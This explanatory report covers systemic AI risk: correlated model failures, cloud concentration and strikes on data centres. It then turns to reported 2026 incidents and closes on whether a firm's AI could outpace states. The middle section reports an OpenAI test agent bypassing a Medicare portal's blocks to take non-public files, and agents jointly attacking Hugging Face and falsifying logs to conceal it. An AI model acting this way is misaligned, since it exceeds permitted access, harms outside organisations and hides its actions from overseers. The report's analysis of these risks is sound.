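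CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses from the outage at $38 million to $581 million. Customers probably lost more, because cyber insurance commonly pays only after an outage has lasted several hours.

### What AI adds

Neither failure involved a frontier AI model, but a hospital that rents one can lose access to it in the same way. A model's mistakes are also harder to detect than a server crash, because the model keeps running. If fifty banks use the same model to screen transactions for fraud, all fifty can miss the same fraud while their systems appear to be working normally.

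A security flaw can spread in the same way, because someone who finds an input that makes a model ignore its instructions can try it on every institution that uses the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a small number of models already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so one vulnerability could cause failures in several sectors at once. Choosing a smaller developer may not help. Many open models are trained partly on the outputs of a few frontier models, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) raises the possibility that they inherit those models' weaknesses.

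AI can also put the same flaw into software that different people wrote. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found consistent vulnerabilities in code from several language models and identified their training data as the most plausible source. Two ministries could hire different contractors who use different AI assistants and still end up with the same flaw in their systems.

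Insurers worry about shared failures because they usually rely on customers having accidents at different times. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) counts dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure, but says the damage is limited because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup works well if the first provider goes offline, but less well if its model gives a bad answer, because someone has to notice the error and the second model may make the same one.

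### Why everyone picks the same tool

Computer scientists call heavy reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even when the shared system doesn't fail. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own reviewer or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes its highest-ranked remaining applicant.

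An invented example shows how this can go badly. Three people apply for a job, and only one is good. A firm's own reviewer ranks them correctly 50% of the time and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Each ranks them at random the rest of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
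|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewer | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| The algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45.0% chance of hiring the good applicant, compared with 45.8% if they had both used separate reviewers. The chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 91.7% to 90%. With separate reviewers, an applicant overlooked by the first firm gets a fresh chance at the second, but when both firms use the algorithm, the second takes the next name on the same faulty list.

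Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that creates this trap. A much better algorithm avoids it; in the example, the loss disappears once the algorithm ranks correctly more than 75% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare.

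For infrastructure, losing an independent second check matters more than slightly worse average performance. If two national cyber agencies use the same model to search the same software for vulnerabilities, the second may find little that the first missed. An attacker using a different model might find the vulnerabilities that both agencies missed.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means that sharing made no difference. The ten payment systems with a shared provider would have a ratio of 10¹⁸.

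In one set of experiments, Bommasani and colleagues used German credit records and US census data to train groups of models for related tasks, such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. The models in some groups all learned from the same people's records, while those in other groups each learned from a separate sample of the same data. Models that shared training records generally failed the same people more often. Checking each model's accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the two kinds of group were about equally accurate.

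The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues found that image systems trained from scratch failed together most, possibly because they had learned the quirks of one small collection of photographs. The researchers had expected more shared failures from systems built on CLIP, a widely used image model. With text, how often systems failed together depended a lot on how developers adapted the shared model. So two governments that build on the same model will not necessarily have the same failures, especially if they adapt it heavily. However, the models studied were far smaller than today's, and many institutions now use frontier models with little adaptation.

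### Whether another company's model is a real alternative

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing.

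Agreement between two models was only two to seven percentage points higher when they came from the same company. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If this trend continues, a government that keeps the two best models available so that one can back up the other will have a less independent backup each year.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a plausible wrong answer can attract good models even if they share no defect. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by looking at how often other models gave the same wrong answers. Agreement among their 38 models was still higher than chance would produce.

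Tieman and Markou also looked for a better guide to whether models are independent than who developed them. They used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns two models shared in their answers to open-ended questions. On separate tests, pairs with fewer shared patterns made about half as many excess shared errors (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance). A government could use such a measure when choosing a second supplier, but shared patterns are only moderately linked to shared errors, and even the most dissimilar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

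Combining several models helps less than it seems to because their errors are correlated. If N models each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated both quantities for seven models making trading decisions. The part of a single model's behaviour that they could not explain as a response to mispricing had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Averaging many such models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

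Computer programs show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Letting five of them vote improved reliability less than half as much as a vote among five independent programs would have.

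### Banks and markets

Financial regulators have thought about joint failures longer than most, because banks can fail together even when each looks sound. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, and the Bank of England examined AI in recent reports. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites these reports and work by the International Monetary Fund and the international body of securities regulators as identifying two ways AI could threaten financial stability. These are concentration, where many firms depend on a few suppliers, and correlation, where many firms make the same decision at the same time.

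The Financial Stability Board's 2024 report listed dependence on outside suppliers as a vulnerability, alongside correlated markets, cyberattacks and unreliable models. In 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. A 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority suggests that cloud supply is more concentrated than model supply. The top three cloud providers made up 73% of the cloud suppliers that financial firms named, while the top three model providers made up 44% of the model suppliers.

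Ross and colleagues tested the second danger in a simulated market for a single asset, where language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the models made the market steadier, and the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as their share of the traders grew. The researchers then falsely told every model, in identical commentary, that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

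The experiment was a severe test, because real traders don't all read the same eight comments. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how well they follow instructions. Still, it shows why similarity between models can be harmless for years and then become dangerous when the information they share is wrong.

Models may also be less prone than people to panic by following the crowd. Hansen and Lee used language models to repeat an experiment in which financial professionals had to decide whether to trust their own information or follow others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. But a crash doesn't require copying, because traders who never look at each other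 will still sell together if they all reason alike from the same news.

The European Union has begun to supervise some of the suppliers directly. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, EU financial authorities name the technology companies most critical to the financial sector. The first list, published in November 2025, has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but if a bank uses their models through a listed cloud provider, the authorities can at least inspect that provider. Supervisors can use these powers to find missing backups, but not to create a second supplier where none exists.

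### When data centres become targets

In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The attacks disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. They are thought to be the first deliberate air attacks on data centres in a conflict (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

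Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to reveal how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment. A strike that landed nearby could have been a deliberate attack that missed, or an accident that Iran later claimed was deliberate. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but no outsider has established whether the strikes affected any of it.

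A bank that rents space in a commercial cloud therefore shares a building with the provider's other customers, and an attack aimed at them may hit the bank too. Cloud providers spread a region's servers over several sites so that a fire or a power cut at one doesn't stop the others. This works for accidents because they rarely happen at two sites on the same day, but an attacker can strike two sites deliberately, as the two direct hits in the Emirates show. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, pointed out that an attacker can take a data centre offline just by knocking out some of its cooling equipment.

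Physical damage also takes longer to fix than a faulty file. Amazon immediately warned that recovery would be slow. On 24 March it said that drone activity had disrupted its Bahrain service again and that it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere in the world, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). This is an advantage of using a global provider, since a bank with one data centre of its own would have had nowhere to move. But some countries require banks to keep their data within their borders, and moving data also requires network connections to carry it abroad. Kahn notes that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea, which was also under threat at the time.

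All this happened to data centres that mostly served ordinary customers. A state that feared a rival's AI project might have a stronger reason to attack the data centres where that project trains its models.

### When sharing is safer

Amazon and Microsoft usually defend their systems far better than a small country's tax office could. Amazon's engineers found an obscure fault in the middle of the night in less than an hour. Their outage lasted 14 and a half hours, less than 0.2% of the year, while a system that is down 1% of the time loses 88 hours a year. A ministry that left the cloud to run its own servers might well avoid the next major cloud outage but have more downtime overall.

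Suppose the provider behind the ten payment systems fails 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% for each of the systems it replaced. Each country's downtime falls from 88 hours a year to about nine. Whether the group is safer depends on how much worse it is for all ten to fail at once. If one system failing alone does 1 unit of harm, ten separate systems cause an average of about 0.1 units at any moment. The shared provider causes less than this as long as a joint failure does less than 100 units of harm, which is ten times as much per country as when one country's system fails alone.

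For most government work, a shared failure would do much less than 100 units of harm, the limit above which sharing becomes the worse choice. If ten tax offices close on the same afternoon, the result is hardly worse than if they close on ten different afternoons, so the more reliable provider is the better choice. A shared failure of payments or emergency calls is more harmful, especially if it lasts for days, because shops run out of cash, hospitals run out of supplies, and neighbours with the same problem have nothing to spare. If the provider were no more reliable than the old systems, the limit would fall to 10 units, and any extra harm from failing together would make sharing the worse choice.

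A provider's reliability against accidents is also weak evidence of how it would withstand deliberate attacks, because a shared provider is a more valuable target. Anthropic estimates that an attack on a typical Glasswing partner would affect more than 100 million people. Panchbhai's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* quotes the company as adding that such an attack would have "important ramifications for both global and national security". The estimate covers everything from a brief inconvenience to a life-threatening failure, and Anthropic had an interest in making its programme sound important. But the order of magnitude is believable, because accidents at two of the first partners, CrowdStrike and Amazon's cloud business, had already caused disruption in many countries.

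A large provider's better defences make a successful attack less likely, but concentrating many customers in one company makes such an attack more damaging and gives attackers a reason to try harder. The large provider is probably still safer against ordinary criminals, who mostly look for easy victims. However, a state with time and money may prefer to spend a year breaking into one company that serves fifty governments rather than attack each government's systems separately.

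No single government has much reason to avoid the more reliable provider, because its own citizens get the whole benefit and its choice adds only a little to the risk that everyone's systems fail together. The two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model are in a similar position. A government can still use the better provider and limit its own exposure by keeping a backup that can do the essential work and shares as little as possible with the main system. A second American cloud would have helped during the October outage, but Washington can give two American suppliers the same order, and two leading models may make the same mistake. For a few days, cash and paper records may be a better backup for a country's shops and hospitals.

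## What happens when a private firm's AI enters another country's systems

An AI agent, a program that uses a model to work through a task on its own, can hurt an organisation that has never dealt with the firm running it, whereas a cloud outage hurts people who rely on the provider. In 2026, agents from several American firms got into outsiders' computers, including one belonging to the Australian government, without anyone at the firms intending it.

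### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, OpenAI was testing an internal agent by having it research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent got around this and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

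OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion only because its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July, which led it to review billions of old test and training runs. By 12 August its security team had a record of the intrusion. OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

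| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record | 54 |
| From the internal record to the email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| From the prime minister's office to the public | 5 |
| Total | 97 |

The damage was small. OpenAI said its agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as it could tell, no patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles also thought the agents' visits to three other government sites were normal. By October, however, OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

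Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was most critical of the delay. His government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government is considering whether the intrusion broke Australian law and whether to make firms report such incidents.

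### Other intrusions

The attack on Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack during a security test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September.

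OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer, which does not necessarily mean they got into them. The Associated Press reported in September that the company had disclosed the probing and, within hours, paused training of its latest models.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Some of these disclosures probably came about three months late. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms, though the inquiry seems to have begun before the Hugging Face disclosures. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found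 no similar intrusion into Australian government sites.

Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The article calls this the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems. It may be the first case disclosed, but some of Anthropic's tests took place earlier.

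The firms found most of these cases by searching their own records, so which firms appear on the list probably depends more on who has searched than on whose agents behave worst. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

### When a company's act counts as a state's

Australia can hold the United States responsible under international law only if the intrusion counts as an act of the United States and breaks an obligation that the United States owed to Australia. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on both points in a set of articles completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of these articles as a statement of existing law, though the articles are not a treaty.

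A state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. Article 4 makes it responsible for its own organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence agencies, and OpenAI is not one of these. Article 5 extends this to companies to which the law gives some governmental authority, such as a private firm that runs a prison, but only for what they do in that role. OpenAI sells software to the Pentagon, but a sale alone is not an exercise of governmental authority, and in June OpenAI was testing a product for its own purposes.

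Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has required a high degree of control. In 1986 it found that the United States had funded, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because nobody had shown that American officials had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

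The US government has power over American AI firms. A week before the Medicare intrusion, it made Anthropic take its newest models offline within an evening. But the power to stop a company doesn't show that the government directed a particular operation, and there is no public evidence that any American official knew about or ordered OpenAI's test.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible afterwards by adopting someone else's act as its own. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and decided to keep the hostages. The court treated the occupation as Iran's act from then on, but not the initial attack. The Medicare intrusion would become an American act in this way only if Washington adopted it as its own, and defending OpenAI against criticism would not be enough to do that.

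None of the four articles therefore makes the Medicare intrusion an act of the United States. That would change if the National Security Agency had been running the same agent on the same task, even though the two intrusions might look identical to the Australian government. The agency's conduct would fall under Article 4, and the United States probably could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent had exceeded its instructions, because Article 7 makes states responsible for organs that exceed their authority.

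Even then, Australia would have to show that the United States had broken an obligation. States spy on each other constantly, and they disagree about whether copying files from a foreign government's computer, without damaging anything, is unlawful in itself.

### The duty to prevent harm

A state can be responsible for failing to act even when it is not responsible for the harmful act itself. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them so close to the coast without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had warned no one. The court said that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

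The word "knowingly" limits this duty. The court refused to assume that a state knows about everything that happens on its territory, but it allowed the victim state to prove knowledge by circumstantial evidence, because the other state usually controls the direct evidence.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies the principle to cyber operations. A state that knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory for a cyber operation with serious adverse consequences for another state must take feasible steps to end it. Most of the lawyers did not think a state had to monitor its networks or take general precautions against operations that had not begun. The manual is not legally binding, and some governments, including Britain's, doubt that international law yet imposes such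 a duty in cyberspace.

Australia would have a weak claim under this rule. The intrusion did little damage, and it ended long before OpenAI noticed it, so the US government could hardly have stopped it.

The knowledge requirement will be easier to satisfy in future. Since the Hugging Face attack, Washington has known that test agents can stray into outsiders' systems, and its June order to Anthropic showed that it has a feasible way to stop a model quickly. It has also started asking for precautions. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that firms that signed a voluntary accord with the White House must set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 for controls to prevent, among other things, their models from unexpectedly accessing outside systems. If an American firm's agent were disrupting a foreign hospital and that country's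 government told Washington, a failure to act would look much more like Albania's.

### What the victim may do in return

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the harm. Article 49 allows countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act. They must be proportionate and may not involve force. If a state takes countermeasures against another state that turns out not to be responsible, the countermeasures are themselves illegal, even if it made an honest mistake.

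Australia therefore had no lawful basis for countermeasures against the United States over Medicare. It could still do anything that needs no special justification, such as dropping OpenAI as a supplier, and it could investigate the company under Australian law. These options give Australia some leverage because OpenAI does business there and sent a senior executive to apologise. A small country where the firm has no office and few customers would have less leverage.

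As an exception, Article 25 lets a state plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, even if the state cannot prove who is responsible. A country whose power grid was failing under a cyberattack might use this plea to justify disabling the foreign servers behind the attack, provided this did not seriously harm an essential interest of the country hosting them. Protecting a statistics portal would not qualify. The Corfu Channel case shows the legal risk of acting without permission. After the explosions, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence, and the court ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty.

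### How an accident could escalate

Governments do not always wait for legal proof before they retaliate, and they may be wrong more often if they keep assuming that serious intrusions are state-directed. Hypothetically, if 90% of serious intrusions into a government's systems are state-directed and the rest are accidents, a government that retaliates every time is wrong in 10% of cases. If the state-directed share falls to 50%, it is wrong in half.

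The number of mistakes can rise even faster than the rate, because the share may fall without any state spying less.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| State-directed intrusions | 90 | 90 |
| Accidents | 10 | 90 |
| Share that is state-directed | 90% | 50% |
| Retaliations against a state that did nothing | 10 | 90 |

If retaliating against an innocent state does three times as much harm as leaving a real attack unanswered, retaliation is the better choice only when the probability that a state was behind the intrusion is above 75%. At 90%, the government could retaliate without further evidence, but at 50% it would need more. Getting back to 90% would take evidence nine times as likely to appear after a state attack as after an accident.

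Good evidence of this sort may be hard to find. Falsified logs were once a sign of a human intruder with something to hide, but OpenAI's agents reportedly falsified logs too. Hundreds of agents working together look like an organised campaign. Identifying the model does not establish who was responsible either, since American intelligence reportedly uses Anthropic's models in its own cyber operations.

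The example leaves out criminals, and nobody knows the real shares. It also makes governments look quicker to retaliate than they are. Most respond to foreign hacking slowly, with protests, sanctions or criminal charges, if they respond at all. In the Medicare case, the victim was an ally, the harm was small and the company admitted what it had done. The danger arises in a crisis in which waiting to respond seems risky.

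If Chinese engineers found an American firm's agent inside a power company's network during a confrontation over Taiwan, Beijing might think the United States was preparing for war and disrupt an American network in response. Washington, knowing it had not ordered the intrusion, would see this as an unprovoked first strike, and each government could believe the other had started the conflict. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government could convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

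Governments can also be too forgiving. If they learn to treat a stray AI agent as an accident, a state that wants to spy can claim that its intrusion was an accident too. A government that announced it would never retaliate for AI intrusions would soon face more of them.

### Faster notice and open logs

OpenAI has shown that it can give notice much faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. It could do so because it now monitors test agents as they run, and an alarm goes off when one misuses the internet. Kwon said the company would from now on notify victims even before it fully understood what had happened. Early notice will sometimes be wrong or incomplete, but a government told that an intrusion may have come from a company's AI has a reason to hold off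 retaliating while it checks.

Notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's Medicare email reached a technical team, which marked the incident as low impact, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. That delay was tolerable for a statistics portal but would be far too long in a military crisis. Kwon explained that OpenAI's staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. A reporting requirement could specify which office firms must contact, and OpenAI has said it would welcome such a requirement.

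Such a duty would help less with incidents that nobody detects. OpenAI spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing past agent activity, which few smaller developers could afford. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back only to November 2025. When someone runs an agent on an open-weight model, the developer has no record of what the agent did, so only that person could give notice.

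The victim may want to keep quiet as well. On 18 September, a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. A government can have good reasons to wait, but silence keeps other governments from checking their own systems.

A company's claim that an intrusion was an accident will not always be enough, because a firm covering for its government would say the same. Logs can help show why the intrusion happened, which they seldom do with human hackers, because AI agents often write out their reasoning as they work. METR's investigators examined such records after the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. However, a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its behaviour, and if an agent can falsify logs, investigators need a copy that it cannot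 reach.

Services Australia compared OpenAI's account with its own logs. This comparison shows what the agent did in the victim's systems but not who launched it. To learn that, an outsider needs the firm's records, which a firm will hesitate to show a rival state because they also reveal how its best models work. Firms could partly address this problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs every day. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if the firm later opens part of the log to an investigator whom both governments accept, it proves that nobody has altered that part since the fingerprint was published. It cannot prove that the log was accurate in the first place. Regular outside audits would make the log's accuracy more credible, though they are a broader remedy with drawbacks of their own.

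### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had already led a first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

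The September agreement left most of the difficult questions open. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed some of them in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: what counts as a major risk, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. This is probably the most important condition, because a government can't pass on information it doesn't have. If the intruder had entered a Chinese portal in June instead of an Australian one, a working channel would not have helped, because OpenAI had not yet noticed anything.

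The threshold for reporting matters almost as much. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare case would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold would produce many reports of minor incidents, but officials who exchange them would know whom to call when something serious happens. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

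On 10 November Bessent described the channel as something the two countries were still creating, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

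The leaders' conversation might loosely count as an exchange on AI. The formal dialogue was a separate event, scheduled for 27 November according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, no published report appears to confirm that it took place, or that either government has used the incident channel. The meeting may have happened quietly, but the channel does little to calm a crisis if its existence is uncertain.

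The two countries' armed forces are further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that their working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another, on dangerous encounters at sea, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Even between the militaries, a memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because officials in Washington disagree about it. Naval officers know which government each ship belongs to, but officials on a crisis call about an AI agent may first have to find out whose it is.

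## Whether one firm could become stronger than states

A crisis channel between Washington and Beijing is useful only while governments can control the firms on their territory. The US government had that control in 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its newest models and the company complied within about five hours. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that a leading firm could outgrow this control, without any change in the law, if AI began to improve itself fast enough.

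### Cotra's argument

Cotra, an AI researcher, starts with an analogy to policing. Police need cars to catch criminals who have cars, and she expects people to need AI in the same way to protect themselves from other people's AI. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further.
2. At this faster pace, a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.
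3. Once the gap is large enough, only the leading firm's own system can defend against that system.
4. Governments then depend on the firm, or it outmatches them.

If governments buy a company's AI system, their police and armed forces come to rely on that company. Cotra says a government that runs on AI loyal to the company's chief executive would be like one staffed by foreign double agents. If the company keeps the system to itself, it alone has an enormous superhuman workforce, which might develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

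Cotra doesn't predict this, but she thinks there is "a good chance" that a firm a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research will soon be vastly ahead, depending on how fast progress then becomes. The conclusion also depends on all four premises, so it can be unlikely even if each premise is plausible. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have a 41% chance. If each had a 50% chance, the conclusion would have only a 6% chance.

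### What a three-month lead is worth

Epoch AI's capabilities index can be used to estimate roughly how large a lead in capability a lead in time produces. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a firm three months ahead of its closest rival is about 3.75 points ahead. If progress were ten times as fast, the same three-month lead would be about 37.5 points, which is almost as large as the gap of about 41 points between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026.

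The gap would take time to open. Suppose each firm's progress becomes ten times as fast once its AI reaches a certain level, and the runner-up gets there three months after the leader. The gap grows to 37.5 points by the time the runner-up speeds up, then stays there while both keep up the new pace. If the fast progress lasts only a month for each firm, perhaps because they run short of chips, the gap peaks at 15 points and then shrinks.

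| Months since the leader sped up | Gap in points if fast progress continues | Gap in points if it lasts one month for each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 26.25 | 15 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 3.75 |

A firm whose burst of progress ended early would therefore have its full advantage for only about two months, and would have to turn it into something more lasting before its rival caught up.

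The tenfold pace is an assumption, and nothing close to it has happened. A gap on the index also doesn't measure military power, so a firm could be 37.5 points ahead without owning any weapons or even the building that houses its computers.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to building AI. In September 2026 it introduced an index that rates its own research and engineering work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does all the work without a human. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

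Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work of building AI at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, AI at least did large parts of the task under close direction, but none had reached AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic assessed its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

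The change over six months is striking, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

People can also become the slowest part of the process. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a project needs 80 days of coding and 20 days of review. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the coding took no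 time, the project would be only five times as fast.

The overall pace of progress has changed much less than Claude's share of the work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend. Models take months to develop, though, so a speed-up that began in the summer might not show in released models yet.

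### How strong the feedback would have to be

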